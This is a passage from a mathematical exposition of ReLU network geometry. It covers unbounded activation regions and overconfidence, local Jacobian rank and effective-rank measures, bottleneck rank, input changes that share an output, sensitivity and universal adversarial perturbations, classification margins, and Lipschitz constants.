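A network has finitely many regions, and they cover an infinite space, so some must be unbounded. Eight lines in general position, for example, divide the plane into 37 regions, 16 of them unbounded. Every ray eventually enters one region and stays there, because each pre-activation along it is a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, so after some point none of them changes sign again.

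In that last region, the logits are affine functions of the distance travelled, and this has an awkward consequence for classifiers. A classifier usually reports as its confidence the largest output of the softmax function,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}},$$

which depends only on the differences between logits. If one logit grows faster than all the others along the path, its lead increases without limit and the confidence approaches 100%.

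The worked network does this along the ray from the origin through $x = (2, 1, 1)$. For every $\alpha \ge 1$, the input $\alpha x$ is in the same region as $x$, and

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(3, 6) + (-1, -1).$$

The second logit exceeds the first by $3\alpha$. Its softmax probability is 95.3% at $\alpha = 1$, 99.75% at $\alpha = 2$ and 99.99% at $\alpha = 3$, although only the input's scale changes.

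Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved the general statement in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem*. If no region's matrix has two identical rows, then scaling up almost any input eventually brings the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that the input must be scaled up further to reach the same confidence.

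The exceptions to "almost" are directions along which the leading logits change at the same rate. For example, the direction $(1, 1, -1)$ is in the null space of $A_x$, and moving along it from $(2, 1, 1)$ never leaves the region. The logits therefore stay at $(2, 5)$ and the confidence at 95.3%, however far the input moves. Even then, the output doesn't indicate that the input has become unfamiliar.

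In a bias-free network, scaling up an input raises confidence at any distance, because every region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Doubling the brightness of an image, for example, doubles the lead of the top logit. In a network with biases, the last region on a ray may begin far outside the range of valid pixel values, and the theorem doesn't cover the network's behavior before that region. The theorem therefore rules out softmax confidence as a general detector of unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't imply that every unfamiliar photograph gets a confident label.

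Training data also lie in the unbounded outer regions, not only in the small bounded ones in the middle. In Gaines and Bi's two classification experiments, which treated a hidden layer with 5 or 10 units as the input, regions containing training data were more often unbounded than regions in general. In their regression experiment, which predicted house prices, such regions were less often unbounded. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier needs its bends mainly near the decision boundary between classes, which leaves much of the data in the outer regions, while a regression network has to follow the data and so puts its bends among them.

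## What does the rank of the local matrix measure?

Within one activation region, the rank of the local matrix is the number of independent input changes detectable in the output. It is also the dimension of the region's image, the set of outputs the region produces. The region around $x = (2, 1, 1)$ in the worked network is a three-dimensional cone, but the output there depends only on $t = x_1 + x_3$ and equals $(t - 1,\; 2t - 1)$. As $t$ takes all values above 1, the outputs trace a ray, which is one-dimensional because $A_x$ has rank 1.

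If the rank equals the input dimension, different inputs in the region always have different outputs. If the rank is lower, the network merges whole slices of the region (here, the planes on which $t$ is constant) into single outputs. Beshkov and Einevoll (2024), in *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations*, study the rank because it determines whether the network merges inputs in this way. A classifier has to merge inputs, since it should give thousands of different pictures the same label.

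The rank counts the independent input directions that affect the output, including those in which real data never vary. If the data near $x$ lie on a smooth surface of dimension $m$, their outputs have at most $m$ dimensions, even if the rank is much higher.

### Why the active units limit the rank

Pick a hidden layer $\ell$ with $k_\ell$ active units and write $A_x = B D_\ell C$, where $C$ is the product of everything before the mask and $B$ the product of everything after it. For any input change $\delta$, the mask sets all but $k_\ell$ entries of $C\delta$ to zero, so $D_\ell C\delta$ always lies in a space of dimension $k_\ell$. The linear map $B$ can't turn that space into a larger one. This holds at every hidden layer, and a matrix with $n_0$ columns and $n_L$ rows can't have a rank above either number, so

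$$\operatorname{rank}(A_x) \le \min(n_0,\, k_1,\, \dots,\, k_{L-1},\, n_L).$$

The worked network at $(2, 1, 1)$ has three inputs, two active units in the first hidden layer, one in the second, and two outputs. The bound is therefore 1, and since $A_x$ isn't zero, its rank is 1. Beyond the nearest wall, the second hidden layer has two active units, and the bound and the rank are both 2.

Computing the bound takes only one forward pass, but the rank can be lower than the bound. For example, two active units with proportional incoming weights count as two in the bound but contribute only one direction. The weight matrices limit the rank too, because the rank of a product can't exceed the rank of any factor.

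A skip connection removes the limit. The layer's factor is then $I + D_\ell W_\ell$ instead of $D_\ell W_\ell$. If this factor sends a vector $v$ to zero, then $v = -D_\ell W_\ell v$, so $v$ can be nonzero only at the active units. The null space therefore has at most $k_\ell$ dimensions. In a layer with 100 units, 10 of them active, the plain factor has rank at most 10, but the factor with a skip connection has rank at least 90. (The original ResNet design applies another ReLU after the addition, and the bound holds again for the active units of that ReLU.)

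### Why hidden layers are often the better place to look

A classifier with ten logits has a local matrix of rank at most ten, regardless of its hidden layers. The differences between the logits determine the predicted class, and they can vary in at most nine independent ways. For a network with one output, the rank is either 0 or 1 and only indicates whether the output responds to small changes in the input.

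Researchers therefore often measure the rank of the matrix from the input to a hidden layer. *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) measures ranks in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, up to the last feature layer, which has 2,048 units. Measuring the rank at successive layers also shows where the network loses dimensions. Each layer multiplies the matrix by another factor, so the exact rank cannot rise with depth.

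### Why nobody counts the exact rank of a large matrix

The matrix with rows $(0.1, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.9)$ has rank 1 in exact arithmetic. Single precision can't store these decimals exactly, so the stored matrix has rank 2, with singular values of about 1 and $8 \times 10^{-9}$. Rounding has the same effect in large matrix products. As Feng and colleagues point out, even a little random noise almost surely gives a matrix full rank, so the exact rank of a computed matrix is almost uninformative.

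The table applies several measures of effective rank, some with a cutoff and some without, to the made-up singular values 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.01. The last column shows the results when the largest value doubles to 20 and the others stay the same.

| Measure | Formula | Value | Value after doubling $\sigma_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of $\sigma_i > 0$ | 5 | 5 |
| Count with a fixed cutoff | number of $\sigma_i \ge 1.5$ | 3 | 3 |
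| Count with a relative cutoff | number of $\sigma_i \ge 0.15\,\sigma_1$ | 3 | 2 |
| Entropy-based rank | $\exp\bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\bigr)$ with $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ | 2.98 | 2.36 |
| Participation ratio | $\bigl(\sum_i \sigma_i\bigr)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$ | 2.50 | 1.82 |
| Stable rank | $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$ | 1.30 | 1.08 |

The last three always come in this order, from the stable rank (lowest) to the entropy-based rank (highest), which never exceeds the exact rank. If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, all three equal $k$.

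Doubling $\sigma_1$ lowers four of the six values even though the network responds to every direction at least as strongly as before. Effective rank can therefore fall because the strongest direction has grown, even when the network has lost none of the others. Counting with a fixed cutoff avoids this problem, but multiplying the whole function by 10 can raise that count. Both counts also depend on the chosen cutoff. With a relative cutoff of 1% instead of 15%, the count in the example is 4.

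Different papers use different measures, so their numbers aren't comparable. Feng and colleagues use a relative cutoff. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) uses a fixed cutoff, and *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) uses the participation ratio. Some papers apply the participation ratio to squared singular values, which gives 1.59 for the original spectrum instead of 2.50.

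### How the rank changes with depth

Feng and colleagues measured how the rank falls with depth in two ResNets, two MLP-Mixer-type networks and two vision transformers, using ImageNet photographs. The transformers have no exact local matrix, but they do have a Jacobian. Computing the full Jacobians from the input to each layer of ResNet-50 would have taken more than 150 GB of GPU memory and several days for a single input, so Feng and colleagues kept only the 768 columns for the central 16×16 patch of the photograph. The column space of this partial matrix lies inside that of the full matrix. Any dimension that a layer removes from the partial column space is therefore also lost from the full one, so the exact rank of the full matrix falls by at least as much as that of the partial matrix. The partial ranks fell with depth in all six networks. The paper plots these results but doesn't list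 the values, so the size of the fall is hard to state.

They also prove that the fall is natural for products of many random matrices. Suppose that every layer has $n$ units and that the layers' Jacobians are independent Gaussian matrices. As the depth grows, the $k$-th singular value shrinks relative to the largest by a fixed factor per layer. For wide layers, their formula for this factor is close to

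$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{n}}.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, the 500th singular value shrinks by about 29% per layer relative to the first, while the second shrinks by only 0.05%. At these rates, the 500th falls to 1% of the first after about 14 layers, but the second takes about 9,000. By the theorem, the numerical rank eventually drops to 1, but in a wide network of realistic depth it would still be far above 1. Feng and colleagues found the predicted exponential curves in a random linear network with 50 layers of 1,000 units. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, whose layers are neither random nor independent.

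In trained networks, the effective rank doesn't always fall steadily. Chung and Kim measured the participation ratio through the blocks of several image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a vector for other tasks. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the ratio dropped to about 4 midway through the network and then partly recovered. In Barlow Twins, a convolutional network also trained without labels, the ratio stayed high throughout.

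The recovery is consistent with the rule that the exact rank can't rise. If the singular values at some layer are 10 and 0.1, the participation ratio is 1.02. If the next layer amplifies the weaker direction by a factor of 100, both values become 10 and the ratio rises to 2. The exact rank is 2 in both cases. A low effective rank in the middle of a network doesn't prove that the information in the weak directions is gone, because a later layer may still amplify them.

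### How training changes the rank

Beshkov and Einevoll trained a network with layers of 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 100 units on MNIST and computed the rank at the test images. Before training, the average rank was around half the layer width, as expected from the active-unit bound if about half the units are active. After training, it was close to 7, the low end of an earlier estimate of 7 to 13 intrinsic dimensions for MNIST images. The rank fell much less at random-noise inputs, so training had lowered it mainly where the data are.

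A second experiment varied the target. The inputs were random points with 20 coordinates, and the networks had to predict the sum of the squared coordinates, either exactly or rounded to a few levels. Training lowered the average number of active units when the target had two or three levels, which makes the task resemble classification, and raised it when the target was exact. All the networks minimized squared error, so the difference must come from the target, not the loss function.

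This experiment counted active units instead of computing ranks. Beshkov and Einevoll treat a count of at least 20 as a sign that the region preserves all 20 input dimensions. But the count is only an upper bound on the rank, so a count below 20 shows that the region loses at least one dimension, while a higher count doesn't show that it preserves them all.

Patel and Montúfar connect the rank with the density of walls near the data. They add small random noise to the biases and define the local complexity, $\mathrm{LC}$, as the expected amount of wall per unit volume around a data point, averaged over the data. A unit adds most to it where its pre-activation is near zero and its gradient is long. The gradients of a layer's units are the rows of the matrix from the input to that layer, so the rank of this matrix enters too. Writing $\mathrm{LR}_\ell$ for the average number of its singular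 values that are at least $\epsilon$, they prove that

$$\frac{\mathrm{LC}}{n_0\, C_{\text{bias}}} \le \sum_\ell \sqrt{C_{\text{grad}}^2\, \mathrm{LR}_\ell + \epsilon^2 n_\ell}.$$

Here $C_{\text{bias}}$ depends only on the noise, $C_{\text{grad}}$ is an upper limit on the length of any unit's gradient, and $n_\ell$ is the width of the layer. Low ranks force the walls near the data to be sparse if the gradients stay bounded, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this if training lengthens the gradients while lowering the ranks.

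Their theory assumes a network with one output, whose full local matrix has rank at most 1, so they measure the rank at hidden layers instead. In an experiment with four layers of 200 units, trained to predict one set of Gaussian variables from another, the rank and the density of walls moved together, and the rank dropped suddenly late in training. They report that the rank changed in a much more complicated way on other data sets.

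### Is a low rank good or bad?

A classifier needs to merge inputs, but an encoder has to keep whatever later tasks may need, so a low rank can be a handicap for an encoder. Chung and Kim tested this on 26 pretrained encoders, mostly vision transformers. In their main task, an encoder has to match a simple arrangement of shapes, such as a circle to the left of a square, to the same arrangement in different colours. The wrong answers contain the same shapes in other positions, so recognizing the shapes isn't enough.

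They estimated the leading singular values of each encoder's Jacobian from a limited number of random directions, computed the participation ratio from them, and averaged it over ImageNet images. This ratio correlated with accuracy on the task at $r = 0.69$, whereas three measures of how evenly the encoder's output vectors are spread had correlations of at most 0.11. Barlow Twins had a ratio of 28.8 and an accuracy of 44.6%, while a large ConvNeXt trained on labels had a ratio of 14.1 and an accuracy of 16.0%.

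The correlation depends heavily on three encoders, Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV, which had the highest ratios and accuracies and are the only ResNet-50 networks in the set. Without them, the correlation in the published table drops to about 0.46. Only five of the 26 encoders exceeded 25% accuracy, the chance level that Chung and Kim give, which means much of the remaining variation is among networks that can't do the task.

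Two further results support them. Before training, all 26 networks had similar ratios on noise images (30.9 on average), and these didn't predict later accuracy, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the differences. Training lowered the ratio in every network, to 18.4 on average. Among 13 versions of CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, the ratio correlated at 0.69 with performance on a different test, telling correct captions of photographs from slightly altered ones. Chung and Kim warn against treating the ratio as a general measure of quality.

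### Why deep networks might prefer low rank

Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Jacot argues in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) that in very deep networks this penalty acts almost like a penalty on rank.

The argument is easiest to follow without ReLUs. Suppose a linear network with $L$ layers passes on one direction with an overall gain of $\sigma$. The sum of squared weights is smallest when every layer has a gain of $\sigma^{1/L}$, which contributes $\sigma^{2/L}$ per layer. For a matrix with gains 9 and 0.01, the smallest sum per layer is 9.01 with 2 layers, 1.88 with 20 and 1.98 with 200. It tends to 2 as $L$ grows, because $\sigma^{2/L}$ tends to 1 for every positive $\sigma$. With enough layers, the sum per layer is therefore close to the number of directions the network passes on, almost regardless of their gains.

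ReLUs only insert masks into the product, and these can't make it cheaper to produce a given matrix. If $R(f)$ is the smallest sum of squared weights and biases with which a network of depth $L$ can compute the function $f$, then at every input where $f$ has a Jacobian,

$$\sum_i \sigma_i(A_x)^{2/L} \le \frac{R(f)}{L}.$$

As $L$ grows, the left side tends to the rank of $A_x$. The limiting cost per layer is therefore at least the highest rank of $A_x$ over all inputs $x$, which Jacot calls the Jacobian rank.

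For an upper limit, suppose that the function first compresses its input to $k$ numbers and then computes the output from those, with both steps piecewise linear. A very deep network can do the first step in its early layers and the second in its last layers, and merely copy the $k$ numbers in between. (On a bounded set of inputs, a constant shift keeps the numbers positive, so the ReLUs don't alter them.) Each copying layer costs $k$, and in a deep enough network nearly all layers are copying layers. The smallest possible $k$ is the bottleneck rank of $f$. So

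$$\text{Jacobian rank} \;\le\; \lim_{L \to \infty} \frac{R(f)}{L} \;\le\; \text{bottleneck rank}.$$

Jacot conjectures that the limit equals the bottleneck rank. The theorem applies to fully connected networks that are wide enough, on a bounded set of inputs. It concerns the weights with the smallest norm that represent a given function, and training may not produce them.

The first inequality is weak at realistic depths. With 13 layers, a gain of 0.01 still contributes 0.49 to the sum, about half as much as a gain of 1. Jacot trained a 13-layer network with 100 units per layer on 500 examples of a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. The activations in the middle layers had approximately rank 4, and the ReLUs there had almost no effect, as expected from the copying argument. But the squared norm of the parameters divided by the depth was about 6, which is large enough to also allow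 four gains of 1 and four of 0.01.

The argument also predicts that very deep networks may underestimate the rank. A function of rank 1 can fit any finite training set by projecting the inputs onto a line and then mapping that line to a curve through the required outputs. In a deep enough network, this solution has close to the smallest possible parameter norm, even if the true function has rank 4. With more data, the curve has to be longer and steeper, which requires a larger norm, so Jacot expects a range of depths at which the solution with the smallest norm has the correct rank. In his experiments, gradient descent never underestimated the rank, even in very deep networks, probably because it reached a different local minimum.

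*On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) proves both limits for infinitely deep residual networks as the weight-decay penalty goes to zero. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) extends the lower limit from piecewise linear functions to all functions with bounded slopes, but whether the upper limit extends in the same way is still open. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) finds that, in the first stage of training, most layers have approximately rank 1, though a few near the input may have higher rank. It conjectures that the bottleneck rank then grows step by step.

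Other work concerns the rank of the weight matrices. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, note that approximately low-rank weights and activations are often observed in trained deep networks, and prove that a network with such weights needs fewer training examples to generalize. Low-rank weights aren't evidence of successful learning, though: *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) reports experiments in which stronger weight decay lowered the stable rank of the weight matrices even in networks with few layers and many classification errors. A literature overview, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that the proofs linking weight decay to low rank apply to idealized settings.

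### Low rank at every input, many dimensions overall

A low rank at each input doesn't mean that the network as a whole uses few dimensions, because different inputs can have different row and column spaces. The worked network is an example. At $(0, \tfrac14, \tfrac12)$ only the third unit of the first hidden layer and the second unit of the next layer are active, and the local matrices there and at $(2, 1, 1)$ are

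$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both local matrices have rank 1. The output of the first depends only on the difference between the first and third inputs, and the output of the second depends only on their sum. The outputs move along $(1, -1)$ in one region and along $(1, 2)$ in the other, and together these directions span the output plane.

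The gap between Jacot's two ranks has the same source. His example, corrected here because its two cases were swapped, is a function that takes a point in the plane and shrinks the coordinate with the larger absolute value until both have the same absolute value, keeping the signs. So $(3, 1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$ and $(-2, 5)$ becomes $(-2, 2)$. Within each linear region, the output depends only on the coordinate with the smaller absolute value, so the local matrix has rank 1, and so the Jacobian rank is 1. But the outputs form two diagonal lines that cross at the origin, and the function leaves every point on those lines unchanged. A bottleneck of one number would have to encode the whole cross continuously on a single line without giving two points the same code. This is impossible, so the bottleneck rank is 2.

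If a classifier has bottleneck rank 1, its classes are arranged along a line, so no more than two can meet at any point of a boundary. On a problem with four classes in the plane, Jacot found points where three classes meet in two-layer networks but not in nine-layer ones. Knowing that every local matrix has rank 1 wouldn't be enough to predict the absence of such points.

Measuring the overall dimension requires combining many inputs. One way is to stack their local matrices, as Wang and colleagues did with one row per input. Stacking the two matrices above gives a matrix of rank 2. Another way is to analyze the hidden activations of a whole data set. Feng and colleagues measured how many leading principal components of the last feature layer, the directions in which the features vary most across images, a classifier needs to retain 95% of its accuracy. ResNet-50 needed 131 of 2,048, and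 the small vision transformer ViT-T needed 109 of 192. These numbers describe the whole data set and can be higher or lower than the rank at a single image.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. MAE is an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images. Its ViT-B/16 version has one of the highest participation ratios in Chung and Kim's table (27.9), so it responds to small changes in many directions. Yet a single direction accounts for about two thirds of the variance of its output vectors across ImageNet.

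Local rank has its clearest meaning in an autoencoder, a network trained to output its own input. Jacot considers data that lie on a $k$-dimensional surface made of flat pieces. If the autoencoder reproduces the data exactly and its local matrix has rank $k$, then it projects inputs near a data point onto the surface. This preserves changes along the surface and removes noise in the directions that the projection sends to zero. Researchers interpret the effective rank of image denoisers in the same way. The whole surface can still span many more than $k$ dimensions, because the projection changes from one region to the next.

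## Which input changes does the network respond to, and which does it ignore?

The rank counts the input directions that affect the output near $x$. The row space and the null space identify them. At $x = (2, 1, 1)$ in the worked network, the row space is the line through $(1, 0, 1)$, so every input change splits as

$$\delta = \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_3}{2}\,(1, 0, 1) \;+\; \Bigl(\frac{\delta_1 - \delta_3}{2},\; \delta_2,\; \frac{\delta_3 - \delta_1}{2}\Bigr).$$

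The first term lies in the row space and the second in the null space. For example, $(0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$ splits into $(0.15, 0, 0.15)$, which produces the whole output change of $(0.3, 0.6)$, and $(0.05, 0.1, -0.05)$, which does not change the output. For a larger matrix, the row-space part is the sum of $(v_i^{\mathsf T}\delta)\,v_i$ over the right singular vectors with positive singular values.

You can't tell from the null space alone how far the input can move in a direction before the output changes. The output stays at $(2, 5)$ for any shift along $(1, 1, -1)$, but along $(0, 1, 0)$ it stays there only for shifts between $-1/3$ and $1$. A shift of $2$ along $(0, 1, 0)$ gives $(3, 7)$.

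Two inputs can also share an output even when their difference is not in the null space. The input $(1.5, 2.5, 0.5)$ also gives $(2, 5)$, although applying the map at $x$ to it would give $(1, 3)$, because this input lies in another linear region, where a different matrix applies.

### Reachable output changes

The output changes that small input changes can produce form the column space. In the worked network, this is the line through $(1, 2)$, so no small input change can raise one logit and lower the other. The gap between the logits can still change, because the second changes twice as much as the first. If the column space were the line through $(1, 1)$, both logits would change by the same amount and the class probabilities would be locally constant.

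An output change can be reachable but require a large step. The shortest input change that produces a reachable $y$ is

$$\delta = \sum_{\sigma_i > 0} \frac{u_i^{\mathsf T} y}{\sigma_i}\, v_i,$$

so output directions with small singular values need long steps. For $y = (1, 2)$ the formula gives $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$.

If the input changes are random with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the output changes have covariance $A_x \Sigma A_x^{\mathsf T}$ as long as the activation pattern does not change. Chung and Kim use this formula to argue that the training objective influences which directions an encoder responds to. Barlow Twins penalizes correlations between output coordinates, so its loss acts directly on this covariance. A classification loss, to first order, constrains only the directions that separate the classes and barely constrains the rest of the Jacobian. This simplified argument fits the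 high effective ranks they measured for Barlow Twins.

### Inputs that share a hidden layer's output

If two inputs produce the same activations in one hidden layer, everything after that layer is the same for both. Behrmann and colleagues worked out which inputs share the output of a single ReLU layer. Each active unit gives an equation that the input must satisfy, because the unit's activation equals its pre-activation, while each inactive unit gives only an inequality, because its pre-activation could be any number up to zero.

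If the weight rows of the active units have rank equal to the input dimension, the equations have only one solution, so no other input shares the output. Otherwise the solutions extend along the null space of those rows as far as the inequalities from the inactive units allow. In the first layer of the worked network, two units are active at $x$, and the solutions to their equations form the line $(2, 1, 1) + t\,(1, 1, -1)$. The inactive unit stays inactive only when $t \ge -1/2$, so the inputs that share the layer's output form an infinite ray. A fourth unit with weights $(1, 0, 0)$ and bias $-5$ would be inactive at $x$ and would stay inactive only when $t \le 3$, which would shorten the ray to a segment.

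In general, the set is bounded if moving far enough in any direction in that null space would activate at least one inactive unit. A linear program can test this by checking whether the origin lies in the interior of the convex hull of the inactive units' weight rows, after they are projected onto the null space. The set can be bounded only if there are more inactive units than null-space dimensions. The inequalities could also leave a single point, but only if the boundaries where many of these units switch on happened to meet there.

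Behrmann and colleagues ran the test on an MNIST network with 3,500 units in its first hidden layer, chosen so that about 784 units, one per pixel, would often be active. They treated images with at least 784 active units as uniquely determined. Images with between 723 and 784 active units had either bounded or unbounded sets, and those with fewer than 723 had only unbounded sets. Where the sets were bounded, the equations already determined the image so closely that any remaining differences were imperceptible.

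With fewer first-layer units, an image can change visibly without changing the activations. For a network with 100 first-layer units, Behrmann and colleagues altered a picture of a 3 to look like a 6 and like a 4 while keeping the first-layer activations exactly the same, so the network has to give all three pictures the same label. This is the reverse of an adversarial example, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it.

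*Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023) built on this work to derive a computable test of whether a layer maps different inputs in a ball to different outputs, along with formulas for recovering the input. According to *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024), the problem is not fully understood even for a single layer, particularly how to check actual weights numerically.

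### Directions the network almost ignores

The network hardly responds to input changes along a direction with a tiny singular value, even though that direction is not in the null space. Switching off one unit can create such a direction without changing the rank. For example, a layer with two inputs and three active units with weight rows $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0, 1)$ has singular values 1.42 and 1. If the third unit switches off, the two remaining rows are nearly parallel and the singular values become 1.42 and 0.07. The rank is still 2, but the gain in the weakest direction has fallen by 93%.

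Behrmann and colleagues looked for this effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and didn't find it. The masks lowered the singular values only slightly, apparently because the remaining units were redundant enough to compensate for the masked ones. The singular values changed more with depth. Over the first five layers, the largest singular value of the matrix mapping the input to each layer grew, while the small ones shrank considerably (medians over 50 test images). The number of positive singular values dropped sharply at the sixth layer, which downsamples.

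They describe this as a trade-off. A layer that removes its weakest directions maps more inputs to the same output, but what remains is easier to invert reliably. In a narrower network, the masks in the fifth layer removed the smallest singular values, which reduced the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest remaining one.

### Worst-case and average sensitivity

The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ is the worst-case sensitivity, the longest output change that an input change of length 1 can produce. For the average case, suppose that every input coordinate changes independently, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The cross terms average out, so the expected squared output change is

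$$\mathbb{E}\,|A_x\delta|^2 = s^2 \sum_{i,j} (A_x)_{ij}^2 = s^2\,\|A_x\|_F^2.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|A_x\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. If the network has $n$ inputs, the root-mean-square response to a step of length 1 in a random direction is $\|A_x\|_F/\sqrt n$. In the worked network this is $\sqrt{10/3} \approx 1.83$, while the largest possible response to a step of that length is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$.

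The difference is much larger for images. With 784 pixels and 10 logits, the Frobenius norm is at most $\sqrt{10}\,\sigma_1$, so the gain in the worst direction is at least about 9 times the typical gain in a random one. If one singular value dominates, the factor is about 28. This is why a classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail under a much smaller change in a chosen direction.

### One perturbation for many images

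Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found that the sensitive directions for different images overlap enough for a single perturbation to disturb the network's response to most photographs. They stacked the Jacobians from the input to one hidden layer at 64 images and looked for the input change that the stacked matrix amplifies most. They limited the largest change to any pixel instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the result is a generalized singular vector, which they computed with a version of power iteration.

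Their perturbations changed each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. In tests on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the perturbations changed the predicted class for up to 60% of images on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. Computing them from 16 images instead of 64 still gave 56% on VGG-19. Perturbations computed from one network also changed the predictions of others, and many looked like edge patterns, which might be because all these networks detect edges in their early layers.

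The singular value is only a rough guide to the damage. In VGG-16, the perturbation for a layer with a singular value of 1,166 changed 52% of predictions, while the one for a deeper layer with a value of 6,283 changed 50%. Singular values tracked the damage better across networks, and were much smaller in ResNet-50 than in the VGG networks. A large response in a hidden layer need not move the logits towards another class. Changing every pixel of a 224×224 colour image by 10 is also a long step, with a Euclidean length of about 3,900 on that scale, so the input almost certainly crosses many walls and the Jacobian only approximates the network's response. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) continues this line of work with sparse perturbations and notes that universal attacks were still relatively rare.

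### Does low sensitivity go with good generalization?

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) compared thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, including 2,160 that classified the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly. The networks differed in width, depth, activation function and training method. On every dataset, networks with a smaller average Jacobian norm at the test images tended to generalize better, meaning that the gap between their training and test accuracy was smaller.

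Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Training on random labels raised both the norm and the gap. Both were lower when the network was trained with data augmentation, used ReLUs instead of a saturating activation function, or was trained on small batches instead of the full dataset. Within a single network, the norm was lower near training images than between them. The number of times units switched as an image was shifted sideways was less useful for comparing networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more units that can switch.

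However, the matrix in these experiments is not $A_x$. Novak and colleagues used the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, and report that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well. If $p$ is the vector of probabilities, the two are related by

$$J_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \bigl(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\mathsf T}\bigr)\, A_x,$$

and the factor in front is close to zero when the network is confident. In the worked network, the softmax Jacobian has a Frobenius norm of 0.090 at $x$ and 0.005 at $2x$, although $A_x$ is the same at both. So the correlation partly reflects confidence, and it's hard to say how much of it would remain for the local matrix alone.

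This also makes sense of their results for single images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. The softmax Jacobian is small when the network is confident, even if its answer is wrong.

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the comparison to convolutional networks, measuring how much the output changes under random input noise. This sensitivity predicted the test loss even before training, which suggests a way to choose between architectures without training them. Dropout and batch normalization lowered both the sensitivity and the test loss. Other work tries to produce the benefit directly by adding a Jacobian norm to the training loss. For this penalty, *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*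 (2025) compares the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value with a norm that measures the output change by its largest coordinate.

### How far away is another class?

The local matrix also gives an estimate of the smallest change that would alter the predicted class. Let $c$ be the predicted class, $k$ another class, and $a_c$ and $a_k$ their rows of $A_x$. The margin is $m = f_c(x) - f_k(x)$. Within the region, a step $\delta$ changes it by $(a_c - a_k)^{\mathsf T}\delta$, so a tie requires

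$$(a_c - a_k)^{\mathsf T}\delta = -m.$$

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so $|\delta|$ must be at least

$$\frac{m}{|a_c - a_k|},$$

and the step that achieves this points along $-(a_c - a_k)$. With several classes, the estimate is the smallest of these distances over all $k \ne c$.

At $x$ in the worked network, the margin is $5 - 2 = 3$ and the difference of the rows is $(1, 0, 1)$. The formula predicts a tie at distance $3/\sqrt2 \approx 2.12$, at the point $(0.5, 1, -0.5)$, but the actual output there is $(0, 1)$. As the input moves from $x$ along $-(1, 0, 1)$, it reaches a wall at distance $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, where both active first-layer units switch off and the margin has shrunk to 1. Beyond the wall, every first-layer unit is inactive and the output stays at $(0, 1)$, so there is no tie however far the input moves in this direction.

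The estimate from $A_x$ is also too large, which makes it dangerous to use as a safety margin. Just past the nearest wall, at distance 0.27, the difference of the rows becomes $(-1, 6, 5)$, and the margin is $-x_1 + 6x_2 + 5x_3 - 4$. This expression equals 5 at $x$, and $(-1, 6, 5)$ has length $\sqrt{62}$, so the two classes tie at a distance of $5/\sqrt{62} \approx 0.64$, near $(2.08, 0.52, 0.60)$. No tie is closer, so the estimate was more than three times the true distance.

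The formula gives the true distance if the result is no larger than the distance to the nearest wall. If the result is larger, we know only that there is no tie closer than that wall. A guarantee for a larger ball has to account for the matrices of the other regions it overlaps.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a network over a set of inputs is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in the set. For a ReLU network on a ball, it is the largest $\sigma_1$ among the matrices of the regions that the ball meets. When an input change crosses several regions, the output change is the input change multiplied by a weighted average of their matrices, and the $\sigma_1$ of that average can't exceed the largest $\sigma_1$ among them. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove the corresponding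 statement for other norms and for functions that need not be piecewise linear.

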